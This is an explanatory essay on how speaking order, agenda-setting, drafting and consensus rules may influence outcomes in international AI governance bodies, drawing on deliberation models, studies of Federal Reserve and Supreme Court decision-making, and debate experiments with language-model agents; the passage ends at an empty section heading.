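# How speaking order and agenda-setting affect decisions in multilateral AI safety bodies

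## What do speaking order, agenda-setting and consensus mean in AI bodies?

Governments now discuss artificial intelligence in at least half a dozen international settings, some new and some decades old. Part of that work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the harm such systems might do. The meetings run much like other diplomatic meetings. Delegates speak in some order, somebody sets the agenda, somebody drafts a text, and many texts are adopted without a vote. Researchers who study committees and treaty negotiations have long asked whether these arrangements change the result, so that a member who speaks first or drafts the text gets more than it otherwise would. Nobody appears to have measured this inside an AI body yet. The evidence comes from formal models, expert committees and older international organisations, and it applies to AI bodies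 better in some respects than in others.

### An invented meeting

Suppose forty states meet in Geneva to negotiate a rule on testing AI models before release. Months earlier, State A persuaded the organisers to put pre-release testing on the agenda and leave off a rival item, monitoring models already on the market. State B wrote the draft, which tells developers to test their models "where appropriate". On the first morning, State C speaks first and asks for ninety days of testing by outside evaluators. State D speaks fourteen times in three days, mostly about definitions. Late on the last evening, the chair, a diplomat from State E, says she sees no objection and brings down the gavel on a text that requires sixty days of testing, where appropriate.

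All five states could go home and claim the result, and each would be claiming something different.

C's claim rests on speaking order, the sequence in which members state their positions. Perhaps the other delegations spent three days negotiating over C's number without asking whether they wanted a number at all. D's claim rests on how often it spoke, which is weaker evidence because a delegation may also speak often when it is losing.

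Agenda-setting means deciding which questions a body takes up, in what order and on the basis of which text. A did this before the meeting opened, getting one question onto the agenda and keeping another off it. Keeping a question from being considered at all is called gatekeeping. It is hard to study because there are no speeches to count when a debate never takes place.

B, the drafter, chose two words that thirty-nine other delegations then left alone. A developer who would rather not test can argue that testing was not appropriate in its case. The phrase is a real one: Article 16 of the AI treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature has states require testing before first use "where appropriate". (The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union.)

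Finally, E's chair decided when to stop. If she had asked her question an hour earlier, while one unhappy delegate was still in his seat, she might not have had an agreement to announce.

The same people can do several of these jobs. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its two co-chairs pick the main topics and draft the summary.

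### Consensus, unanimity and silence

The chair in the invented meeting asked whether anyone objected. She did not ask who was in favour.

Under consensus, a body adopts a text without a vote when no member formally objects. *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide for people who run student simulations, explains that if 192 of the General Assembly's 193 members accept a text and one asks for a vote, there is no consensus. According to the guide, roughly 80% of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus. The Assembly adopted its resolution on the Global Dialogue this way in August 2025. A state with reservations about a text can let it through and then take the floor to explain them.

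Under this rule, a text passes unless someone objects, so silence counts as consent. A delegate who doesn't object has no effect on the outcome, whether they support the text, have no view or dislike it but would rather not say so in front of thirty-nine others. The burden is on the member who disagrees to speak up. The guide's argument for the practice is that Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, and a state that did not vote for one is less likely to implement it. That is a fair point, though a state that merely stayed silent may not be much more willing to carry it out.

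Unanimity is stricter than consensus because every member has to vote in favour. The Council of Europe's treaty contains both kinds of rule. The Conference of the Parties, the meeting of states that the treaty binds, will adopt its own rules of procedure by consensus, so a party that says nothing lets them pass. An amendment to the treaty takes effect only after all parties have told the Council's Secretary General that they accept it, so a government can block one by not replying.

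So a single member can block under either rule, but the rules differ in how much effort blocking takes. Whether a member wants to block depends on the fallback, meaning what happens if no agreement is reached. In the invented meeting, each country would keep its own law, and developers would test as much as that law requires. A state content with that outcome would lose little if the meeting failed.

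### Chairs, secretariats and delegates

A chair runs the meeting and gives members the floor. According to the United Nations' *The Chair's Activities in Guiding the Work of a Committee*, nobody may speak formally without the chair's permission, discussion of an item cannot start until the chair allows it, and the body has not made a decision until the chair confirms it. The chair can also suspend a session for private talks, appoint a facilitator to seek agreement on a hard point, or propose a whole draft text in his or her own name. According to the guide, many experienced chairs regard proposing their own text as a last resort. These are formal powers, and listing them does not show how far a chair can use them before delegates resist.

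A secretariat is the permanent staff that serves the members. Much of its work is clerical, such as booking interpreters, circulating documents and keeping the record. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that the international network of AI safety institutes needs a secretariat, and the duties it proposes include aligning research agendas, managing the admission of members and drafting terms of reference. A secretariat with those duties would also be setting an agenda.

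An instructed delegate must follow a position fixed by their government. The European Union's future seat in the Conference of the Parties will work this way. According to EU Monitor, whenever the Conference is about to adopt something with legal effect, the Council of the EU, where member governments sit, is to decide the Union's position based on a proposal from the European Commission. The EU's delegate therefore cannot change sides on the spot, even if impressed by a speech.

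Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI serve in a personal capacity and can change their minds during a meeting. Findings about how experts sway one another therefore apply fairly directly to the panel, but much less directly to diplomats, whose governments would have to change position.

### Who belongs, who decides and what comes out

The founding documents of several of the main bodies do not specify how members should make decisions. The Assembly resolution that created the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel requires the panel to elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, but does not specify the majority needed to elect them or to approve a report. Either body may have adopted working rules since then.

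The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued its founding mission statement in San Francisco. The statement describes a technical forum and gives no decision rule. In December 2025, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the group had dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the same ten members as at the launch.

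The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, have no charter. Each host decides whom to invite, and each government decides whether to endorse the closing declaration.

The autonomous weapons talks have the firmest rule, which is that decisions require consensus, so one opposed country can block a new measure (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

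| Body | Membership | Formal decision rule | Type of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All governments, plus companies, academics and civil society | None in the founding resolution | Co-chairs' summary of each yearly meeting |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts in a personal capacity, three-year terms, no more than two of one nationality or affiliation | None in the founding resolution | Yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it, and thematic briefs |
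| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US | None in the mission statement | Technical guidance, shared research, joint tests |
| AI summits | Governments that the host invites | No charter; each government chooses whether to endorse | Voluntary declarations |
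| Council of Europe AI convention | Open to Council members, the EU and non-member states that took part in the drafting; others by invitation after entry into force | Consensus for the Conference's rules of procedure; acceptance by every party for amendments | Treaty that binds the states that ratify it, once in force |
| UN expert group on autonomous weapons | States party to the 1980 weapons convention | Consensus | Proposed instrument and recommendations to the parties |

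As of autumn 2026, none of these bodies has produced an AI rule that legally binds a state, though two of them might. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members. The expert group on weapons is at an earlier stage. In November 2026 the parties gave it two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

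The network works mainly on frontier AI, which was also the starting point of the summits. In the other bodies it is one subject among many. The Assembly listed seven themes for the Global Dialogue, including safe and trustworthy systems, computing capacity in poorer countries and open-source software. The resolution limits both UN bodies to non-military uses. The weapons group covers only military uses, and a weapon that picks its own targets may run on fairly simple software rather than frontier AI.

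The Council of Europe's convention covers any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but excludes national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could cause such interference, so a powerful model still in a laboratory may well not be covered. The invented meeting therefore has no close counterpart among these six. In October 2026 around 400 scientists called for a new international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting for advanced AI systems with hacking abilities, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

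### Influence on a text and influence on conduct

Even if State C did move the rule from thirty days to sixty, companies might not test their models for any longer.

A member influences a text when something it does changes the adopted wording. It influences conduct when governments, companies or laboratories go on to behave differently. Researchers can learn about influence on the text by comparing opening statements with the final wording, but to learn about influence on conduct they have to look at what happened afterwards.

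Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article whose title says that signing is easy and complying is harder, reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a treaty, but for now it works mostly as a signal, and governments get some credit for signing. Signing does carry a small duty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, even before it ratifies.

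Ratification alone will not close the gap, because the convention lets each party declare how it will deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, and Ukraine that it will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely mainly on its own AI Act. Parties will therefore apply the article in at least three different ways, even if a delegation fought hard over its wording.

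The network's first guidance document, finished in July 2026, has no legal force. It advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full capabilities. It is too early to know whether evaluators will follow it, but if they do, its drafters will have changed how people test frontier models without any state having agreed to a rule.

### Powerful states may speak early because they are powerful

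In the State C example, suppose that three of the world's largest AI developers have their headquarters in C, and that the chair called on C first because every other delegation wanted to hear it. The final text may then have resembled C's opening statement because of C's importance in AI rather than because C spoke first.

Maybe C would have got its sixty days if it had spoken last, or sent a letter. In that case its place in the order reflected its influence but didn't affect the outcome. Or maybe C had sounded out the others beforehand and asked for something it knew they would nearly accept, so the match between its statement and the outcome shows only that it prepared well. The opposite error is also possible. A strong state that is sure of its veto may wait for others to reveal their positions, and a researcher who found early speakers doing badly in such a meeting could miss a real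 advantage of going first.

The same problem affects chairing, drafting and agenda-setting, and it is worse in AI because expertise is concentrated in a few states. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant international work on AI. The United States was the network's first chair, according to NIST, the American standards agency, and Britain now coordinates it. Both have large institutes and many engineers. If states like these write the drafts because they have the staff, researchers can't tell from the data whether they get what they want because they draft or because they are rich.

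The Global Dialogue offers slightly better evidence of a chair's influence. Its rule on co-chairs led to the selection of El Salvador and Estonia for 2026. Neither is a power in frontier AI, so if the summary favored their views, it would be easier to attribute that to their role as chairs. But the President of the General Assembly chose them, possibly for qualities that would have given them influence anyway. Drawing the speaking order by lot would separate a state's power from its place in the order more cleanly, since a small state would have the same chance of speaking first as a large one. Neither the Assembly's resolution nor the Council of Europe's convention provides for a draw.

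## Why would the first speaker have more influence?

Even if an AI body drew lots for the speaking order, so that the first speaker was on average no richer or better staffed than the others, there would be reasons to expect that speaker to get more than an equal share of what it wanted. One reason is anchoring, the tendency of an early statement or number to pull later judgments toward it. Another is social learning, which means changing one's view because of what earlier speakers' statements reveal. Theorists have modelled both, and some of the effects they find are very large.

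### Everyone moves halfway

*Anchoring in Deliberations* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2018) presents the simplest model. A group has to agree on a number, and each member starts with one that they keep private until their turn to speak. The first member announces their number, and every listener moves halfway towards it. The second member then announces their updated number, which is halfway between their original number and the first member's, and everyone else moves halfway towards that. After everyone has spoken, the group repeats the process in the same order until the members agree. Members move halfway when they consider each other equally reliable.

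Take five states that want a testing rule of strictness 5, 6, 8, 10 and 13 on some scale, and let the mildest speak first. Their positions change like this in the first round:

| | Wanted 5 | Wanted 6 | Wanted 8 | Wanted 10 | Wanted 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| After the first state says 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 9 |
| After the second says 5.5 | 5.25 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7.25 |
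| After the third says 6 | 5.63 | 5.75 | 6 | 6.25 | 6.63 |
| After the fourth says 6.25 | 5.94 | 6 | 6.13 | 6.25 | 6.44 |
| After the fifth says 6.44 | 6.19 | 6.22 | 6.28 | 6.34 | 6.44 |

By the time the state that wanted 13 speaks, it is asking for 6.44, and the group settles at about 6.2. If the strictest state opens and the mildest closes, the same five states settle at about 10.9. The average of their starting positions is 8.4.

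Hartmann and Rafiee Rad prove that the first speaker's opinion gets the most weight in the final number, the second speaker's the next most, and so on down the line. Their theorem states only this ranking, but the exact weights follow from the halfway rule with a little algebra. Every statement halves the gap between any two members. (If a third member is speaking, both move halfway to the same point. If one of the two is speaking, the other moves halfway to them.) After n members have spoken, each member's position consists of 1/2 of the first speaker's starting number, 1/4 of the second's, 1/8 of the third's and so on, plus a leftover 1/2ⁿ of the member's own starting number. The leftovers go through the same process in the next round and split in the same proportions. Speaker i therefore ends up with a weight of

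2ⁿ⁻ⁱ / (2ⁿ − 1).

For five states, the weights are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 parts out of 31. With forty states, as in the invented Geneva meeting, the first speaker would get just over half of the total and the fortieth less than a trillionth. These weights are unrealistic for an actual meeting, but the formula is useful because it shows which assumption gives the first speaker more influence.

That assumption is that listeners move halfway towards each speaker. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad prove that their ranking of speakers' influence still holds if listeners move slightly more or less than halfway, and the same algebra covers larger differences. If listeners move only a tenth of the way, each speaker's weight is nine-tenths of the previous speaker's, rather than half. The five states then settle at about 8.0 if the mildest opens and 8.8 if the strictest does, so the order shifts the result by 0.8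 points instead of 4.6. The states also need seven rounds to get as close together as they would in one round if they moved halfway.

Instructed delegates are probably closer to the second case, although their governments may revise the instructions between sessions. If no delegate can change position, neither the speaking order nor the discussion has any effect. If exactly one state refuses to move while the others keep compromising, the others end up at that state's position regardless of who spoke first, though in practice they would presumably stop compromising at some point. So for states, the ability to hold firm may matter more than speaking first.

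Members also differ in how much others trust them. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad ran simulations in which listeners changed their views less in response to speakers they considered unreliable. The first speaker had more influence even with a reliability of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, when everyone else had 0.9. The effect grew when the first speaker was more reliable. But after an intensive literature search, they found no established evidence of this particular effect in real groups, only anecdotes and some hints from studies of company boards. Transcripts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee are one place to look for it.

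### Speaking first or being influential

Delegates often have to rank a few options rather than agree on a number. In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy simulated groups of 3 to 99 members who each start with a random one of the thirteen possible rankings of three options, counting ties. Members announce their rankings one at a time, and the others shift theirs towards each speaker's by an amount that depends on the speaker's influence, a random score between 0 and 1 that everyone in the group agrees on. After up to five rounds, a majority vote on each pair of options gives the group's ranking, and the researchers check whose original ranking it most resembles.

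In groups of three, the first speaker's original ranking was the closest to the outcome, or tied for closest, in about 54% of runs. In groups of 26 or more, this happened in 35–37% of runs, compared with about 8% for ordinary members, who neither spoke first nor had the most influence. Roughly 8% would be expected by chance in a large group, since one member in thirteen starts with any given ranking.

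The member with the most influence did better than the first speaker in groups of three, coming closest in 63.6% of runs. In groups of seven, that fell to 32.2%, below the first speaker's figure, and in larger groups the most influential member soon did no better than anyone else. This is because many members of a large group have scores close to the highest, so having the highest gives little advantage, whereas only one member speaks first. Speaking first didn't help a member with almost no influence, but in groups of 23 or more, a first speaker who also had the most influence always came closest. That combination is the worrying one for AI bodies, where powerful states may well speak early.

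The advantage shrinks quickly with each later position. In groups of 51, speaking first rather than last brought the outcome closer to the speaker's original ranking by 21.7% of the maximum possible distance. The gain was 10.5% for speaking second, 4.8% for third and 1.5% for fourth, and after that the order made no difference. The first three figures roughly halve at each step, as the weights do in the averaging model.

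The effect is weaker here too when members are stubborn. When they gave their own ranking at least as much weight as the speaker's, the advantage of speaking first dropped from 21.7% to 4.7% on the main measure of distance.

Rafiee Rad and colleagues attribute the first speaker's advantage to the fact that only the first announcement is a member's original view. Later speakers have already shifted their views by the time they speak, so the second partly repeats the first, and the third partly repeats both. The researchers conclude that anchoring can occur even among fully rational people.

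That claim is too strong, at least as applied to the averaging model. In the table above, the second state says 5.5. Anyone who knows the halfway rule and heard the first state say 5 can work out that the second started at 6. Listeners could do the same for each later speaker, recover all five starting positions and settle on 8.4 whatever the speaking order. In the model, they don't do this because they treat each statement as an independent opinion, so they count the first speaker's view again every time someone echoes it. Real people may well make this mistake too. Rafiee Rad and colleagues use "rational" more narrowly, to mean that members willing to move towards a speaker move no further than they need to.

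Both models also keep the speaking order fixed from round to round. Rafiee Rad and colleagues expect that reshuffling it would help little, because everyone has already moved towards the first speaker by the second round. This holds in the five-state example, where all five positions lie between 6.19 and 6.44 after one round, so no later order can take the result outside that range. If the states move only a tenth of the way each time, they are still 4.7 points apart after one round, and reversing the order every round cuts the effect of who speaks first from 0.8 points to 0.2. Changing the order between rounds therefore helps most when the first speaker had little advantage to begin with.

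### When earlier speakers may know something

The halfway rule doesn't explain why anyone moves. In the theory of information cascades, people move because earlier speakers may have good evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines a cascade as a situation in which a person does best to ignore their own private information.

Suppose forty experts must say whether a new AI model is safe to release. Each has privately run a test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and before the tests, safe and unsafe seemed equally likely. They give their verdicts one at a time, without describing their results. Ann speaks first. Her result is safe, so she says safe. Bob speaks second. If his result is also safe, he agrees with her. If it is unsafe, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose Bob also says safe.

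Carol's result is unsafe. She knows that Ann's was safe and that Bob's probably was. She calculates that there is still a 57% chance that the model is safe, so she says safe. Dan learns nothing from this, since Carol would have said safe whatever her test had shown. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. All thirty-eight experts from Carol onwards could have unsafe results without anyone finding out.

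In this example, the first two experts both give the wrong verdict, and take everyone else with them, about 20% of the time. If they disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the process starts again with Carol. For tests that are right with probability p, Bikhchandani and colleagues give the chance that the group eventually settles on the right answer as

p(p + 1) / 2(1 − p + p²),

which is about 75% for p = 0.7. Asking Ann alone would have given 70%. If the forty had shown each other their results and gone with the majority, they would have been right more than 99% of the time.

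A more accurate first speaker can make this worse. If Ann's test were right 71% of the time, and everyone knew it, Bob and the rest would follow her even if their own tests gave the opposite result. The group would then be right 71% of the time instead of 75%.

A cascade is easy to undo, unlike the first speaker's weight in the averaging model. Carol was only 57% sure. If someone published one more unsafe result, the next expert whose own test came out unsafe would say so. Cascades also depend on coarse choices. If Carol could have stated a probability instead of choosing between safe and unsafe, her contrary result would have lowered that probability, and Dan could have learned from it. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that fine-grained choices usually prevent cascades for this reason, except when a nearly right choice is no better than one that is far off. A vote on whether to accept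 a finished report is therefore more prone to cascades than a discussion of how many days of testing to require.

Cascades also need a shared goal. Carol follows Ann because both want to be right about the same model. A delegate whose government wants weak rules learns very little from hearing that two other governments want strict ones.

### Who should speak first when reputations are at stake?

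An expert may also follow earlier speakers in order to look competent. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) models experts who each speak once and are judged by whether they were right when the truth later comes out. They don't care what the group decides. If opinion in the room already leans heavily one way, an expert with weak evidence for the other side will conclude that the evidence is probably wrong and say what everyone expects to hear. Experts are candid only when their evidence is strong enough to match or outweigh the prevailing opinion.

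An old remedy is to let junior members speak first. The Talmud describes the Sanhedrin, the Jewish high court, as hearing junior judges first in capital cases so that the senior judges could not intimidate them. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this isn't always the best order.

Their example has four experts who are right about 62%, 64%, 74% and 83% of the time. One piece of evidence from each multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.67, 1.8, 2.8 and 5 respectively. If the three weaker experts have evidence for yes and the strongest has evidence for no, the group should choose yes when it pools everything, because the three weaker experts' factors multiply to about 8, which is more than 5.

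When the juniors speak first, the two weakest experts say yes, which puts the odds at 3 to 1 for yes. The third expert's evidence is worth only 2.8, so she would say yes whatever she had found, and the listeners ignore her. The strongest expert then says no, which is worth 5 and outweighs the 3, so the group wrongly decides on no. If the strongest speaks third instead, the odds move to 5 to 3 for no. The remaining expert can now change the outcome, so she speaks candidly, and her evidence brings the group back to yes.

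Two weak experts who happen to agree can keep a better one from voicing a different view. With five or more experts of nearly equal ability, sometimes no speaking order solves this problem, because everyone else goes along as soon as the first two agree. The UN's panel of forty may have the same problem if its members are about equally expert and speak in turn. Making one member better informed can even lead to worse decisions, whatever order the group chooses.

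If both answers seem equally likely at the outset, the experts in this model could avoid this problem by submitting their opinions at the same time, because there would be no earlier speakers to fall in line with. But if opinion leans one way before the meeting starts, weaker experts will fall in line with that leaning instead. A strong expert who speaks first and disagrees can then bring opinion back towards the middle, where weaker experts are willing to be candid.

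Ottaviani and Sørensen briefly consider partisan experts, who care about the decision itself. A member known to favour the unpopular option may be the only one still willing to argue for it, which can restart a stalled debate, though a member who is too extreme may end the debate. Diplomats are partisans too. But the researchers can't solve their model in the same way once members want different outcomes, so its results about speaking order don't apply to diplomats with any precision.

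### Exaggeration, conformity and the last word

The averaging model assumes that members say what they think, but a first speaker who understood the halfway rule would do better to exaggerate. The mildest of the five states wants 5, but if it opens honestly, the group settles at 6.2. If it opened at 2.6 and then compromised like everyone else, the group would settle at almost exactly 5. If it spoke last, it would have to start from minus 177 to get the same result. Exaggeration helps early speakers most, at least until the others notice and stop moving halfway.

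People may also go along with earlier votes in public while privately disagreeing. *Group-Decision Making With Balanced Procedures* (Boyer-Kassem and Imbert, 2024) models voters who do this. Private views run from 0 to 1, and each voter must choose between options at 0.25 and 0.75. One voter has a private view of 0.58 and would choose the higher option if left alone. Three people have already voted, two for the lower option and one for the higher, so their votes average about 0.42. If she gives that average as much weight as her own view, she comes out just under 0.5 and votes for the lower option, though her private view is still 0.58. Going along is even easier under consensus, where she would only have to keep quiet.

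The first speaker's advantage also depends on later speakers changing their positions before they speak, but delegates often read out statements that their ministries wrote before the meeting. Suppose the five states speak in the original order, mildest first, and each delegate reads out their state's original number but privately moves halfway towards each number the others read out. After one round, the first four delegates privately favour between 10.2 and 10.7, and the last favours 8.9. The group ends up near the strict end, even though the mildest state spoke first, because the most recent statement counts for half of each listener's view. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad acknowledge that the last speaker may also have considerable influence, and that their model can't represent it.

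A late speaker has also heard what everyone else wants. Experiments with AI agents suggest that this advantage can outweigh the benefits of going first. In *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), groups of three language-model agents planned a trip together, and the researchers rotated the agents through the speaking positions. When the agents wanted similar things, speaking order did not significantly affect whose proposals the group accepted. When their preferences conflicted, the second and third speakers' proposals did significantly better than the first speaker's. Most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after it had asked the others for input.

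Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) found the opposite in *When Order Matters*, which used exam questions with correct answers. They had one stronger model debate two copies of a weaker one over four rounds and took the majority answer. The stronger model won disagreements much less often when it spoke last than when it spoke first, and the group got fewer questions right. Instructing the stronger model to be less agreeable restored some of its influence, which fits the point about holding firm.

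The effect may also wear off. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), agents argued about abortion, climate change and gun violence in all six possible orders. In the early rounds, all the agents leaned further right when the Republican agent opened and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, who had started no longer made much difference.

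These results come from language models, which may not behave like people, let alone governments. Still, the difference between the exam questions and the trip planning makes sense. A scientific panel judging whether a model is dangerous is answering something like an exam question, and an early answer could mislead everyone who speaks later. States bargaining over a testing rule are more like travellers who want to go to different places, and a state that hears the others first may be able to propose something they will accept.

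## Do early speakers sway real committees?

Members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, seem to change what they say after hearing their colleagues. It is much less clear that the speaking order changes what the committee decides. The committee is unusually good for studying this because its members say in turn what they think the rate should be, the order varies from meeting to meeting, and the US Federal Reserve eventually publishes the transcripts.

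In *Sequential Deliberation in Collective Decision-Making*, López-Moctezuma (2018) used the transcripts to estimate that in 36% of meetings, members changed their recommendation because of what earlier speakers had said. The data cover 3,490 recommendations by 57 members at 265 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They exclude Paul Volcker's years as chair, when the committee targeted the money supply, which makes its members' recommendations hard to compare with later ones.

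At each meeting, the staff present options, the members state their preferences one after another, and the chair drafts a decision for a formal vote. Researchers can learn little from the votes, because members dissented in fewer than 6% of them and no chair had ever lost one. Members were more candid before the vote, when a third of their spoken recommendations differed from what the chair then proposed.

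### What members heard and what they already wanted

Suppose a member hears three colleagues ask for a high interest rate and then asks for one herself. She may have learned something from them, but she may also have read the same staff forecast, or she may dislike inflation so much that she nearly always wants a high rate.

López-Moctezuma's model estimates each of these. The staff forecasts help set the starting odds that inflation is a threat. The model assigns a large bias to a member who recommends the high rate regardless of the forecasts, and a high expertise score to a member whose recommendations track the majority's. Because the speaking order changes, the model can also compare the same member's recommendations when she speaks after different colleagues, sometimes second and sometimes twelfth. If her recommendations vary with what those colleagues said, and neither the forecasts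 nor her usual leaning explains it, the model attributes the difference to hearing them.

Leaving out a small term for strategic behaviour, a member asks for the high rate when

starting odds × her own evidence × evidence from each earlier speaker ≥ (1 − π) / π.

Here π, between 0 and 1, measures how much worse she thinks it is to set rates too low than too high. A neutral member has a π of 0.5, so she needs odds of at least 1. The strength of an earlier speaker's evidence is the chance that the speaker would make that recommendation if inflation were a threat, divided by the chance that they would make it if inflation weren't a threat.

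Suppose a neutral committee member starts with even odds that inflation is a threat, and her own evidence points two to one against it. On that evidence alone, she would ask for the low rate. But a colleague has already asked for the high rate, which he does 90% of the time when inflation is a threat and 30% of the time when it isn't. His recommendation triples her odds of a threat from 0.5 to 1.5, so she asks for the high rate too. If he were a hawk who asked for the high rate 95% and 80% of the time, his recommendation would multiply the odds by only 1.2, and she would still ask for the low rate. A request for the low rate from the same hawk would be much stronger evidence, dividing the odds by four.

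López-Moctezuma did not observe members changing their minds, but estimated the 36% by simulating the model with and without the earlier recommendations and counting how often the results differed. This amounts to four or five people at a typical meeting of thirteen. Individual figures range from 6% for Darryl Francis of the St Louis Fed to 48% for Ben Bernanke.

### Why a better order would have changed so little

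López-Moctezuma also simulated five other speaking orders. The best one put members with the longest careers inside the Federal Reserve first, and it reduced the probability of a mistake by only 3%.

The 3% is consistent with the 36% because the two figures come from different comparisons. The 36% comes from comparing members who have heard their colleagues with members who have heard nobody. The 3% comes from comparing two speaking orders, and in both of them everyone except the first speaker has heard somebody.

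A changed recommendation may not change the decision, either. If two members move up and two move down, the chair faces the same count as before. The chair also hears everyone before drafting. In the model he knows each member's bias and expertise, so he can discount a recommendation that mostly echoes earlier ones, though a real chair might be worse at this.

The actual order was already fairly good. Less biased members tended to speak earlier, as did those with more experience on the committee or elsewhere in the Federal Reserve. Simulated orders that put the most biased or least expert members first did worse than the real one. The 3% is therefore the gain from improving a decent order, and a body with a bad order might gain more. Compared with a chair deciding alone, discussion in the real order raised the probability of a correct decision by 6%. The better orders raised it by about 9%,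 so reordering the speakers would have increased the benefit of discussion by about half.

(Hearing the experienced members first is the reverse of the Sanhedrin's rule, but López-Moctezuma's model leaves out any fear of senior colleagues.)

Neither figure measures whether the first speaker got what they wanted. A hawk and a dove could take turns speaking first, each swaying the committee their way. Both would have good reason to want the first slot, yet the committee might be right just as often as if neither had spoken first. A state with a fixed preference about AI testing would care much more about swaying the committee than about the committee's error rate.

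### Learning or going along

The order in this committee was not random. Under what one former governor called "the wink system," members winked at an official to show when they would like to speak, and the committee's secretary then drew up the list. Two presidents of the New York Fed spoke first at 80% of their meetings. Chen (2018), commenting on the study, points out that longer-serving members went earlier. Members might also have asked for an early slot on days when they had something persuasive to say.

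Chen's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that the model's design may produce "social learning" automatically. The model does not use later inflation to judge decisions. Its estimate of whether inflation was a threat depends largely on what most members recommended, and members get higher expertise scores when they agree with the majority. The members with the highest expertise scores changed their recommendations in 45% of meetings and those with the lowest in 29%, which makes this worry more serious. One would expect the opposite, since people with poor information have the most to gain from listening. But the result would make sense if the scores measured how readily members go along with others rather than how much they know.

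The model's fit is good but not decisive. It correctly classifies 92% of recommendations, compared with 86% for a model in which members have fixed preferences and learn nothing from each other, and 70% for guessing "high" every time.

Chen suggests holding each member's recommendation from each meeting fixed, shuffling the speaking order on paper many times, and checking whether members agree more with those who actually spoke before them than with those placed before them in the shuffled orders. If they don't, the agreement probably comes from everyone looking at the same economy.

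An earlier study by Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea (2012) looked for learning in the recommendations from the 1970s, when Arthur Burns was chair, and found none. López-Moctezuma, who used their data for those years, attributes this to their assumption that all members had equally good information. He may be right, but then whether the records show learning depends on the assumptions used to analyze them. *Deliberation and Policy Outcomes* (Riboni, Ruge-Murcia and Tran, 2025) supports his view with a different method. It measured members' positions from the wording of the transcripts and found that members learn from one another within meetings, although this doesn't show that the first speaker has an advantage.

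López-Moctezuma's study doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal, so there are no published numbers to check his against. Caltech Library's list of his work, *Lopez-Moctezuma Jassan, Gabriel*, describes it as a 2016 monograph, and another version of the abstract gives the same 36%. The 36% is probably best read as a rough estimate of how often members went along with their colleagues for any reason, possibly including a wish to agree. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) counts conformity among the pressures that distort what members say, but finds that the wish to look competent and unbiased outweighs it.

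### The junior justices

The nine justices of the US Supreme Court discuss each case in private and have historically voted in order of seniority. Lopez-Moctezuma and Johnson find that junior justices systematically take their senior colleagues' votes into account. They estimate that the median justice would change her vote in about 30% of cases after learning the votes cast before hers.

Seniority isn't random, but it has an advantage over winking because justices can't choose an early turn on the days when they feel strongly. Justices also move up the order as more senior colleagues leave, so the same person votes after different people over a career. Lopez-Moctezuma and Johnson say their evidence that junior justices respond to senior ones is causal. Lopez Moctezuma's CV (2021) still listed the study as a working paper.

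For comparison, Iaryczower and Shum estimated in 2012 that justices change their initial leaning 44% of the time because of what they learn about the case. Some of that 44% may be due to the influence of colleagues. In the Federal Reserve data, members looked far better informed when López-Moctezuma left the discussion out of his model, because the model then treated what they had learned from each other as their own information.

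Juniors may also follow their seniors without having learned anything from them. Lopes (2019), in *Dissent Aversion and Sequential Voting in the Brazilian Supreme Court*, notes that dissenting creates extra work and damages a judge's reputation. The last justice to vote has particularly little reason to dissent, because the ninth vote can't change who wins unless the first eight have split four to four. The voting record doesn't show whether a junior justice was persuaded by her colleagues or preferred not to write a dissent.

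### Drug panels that stopped voting in turn

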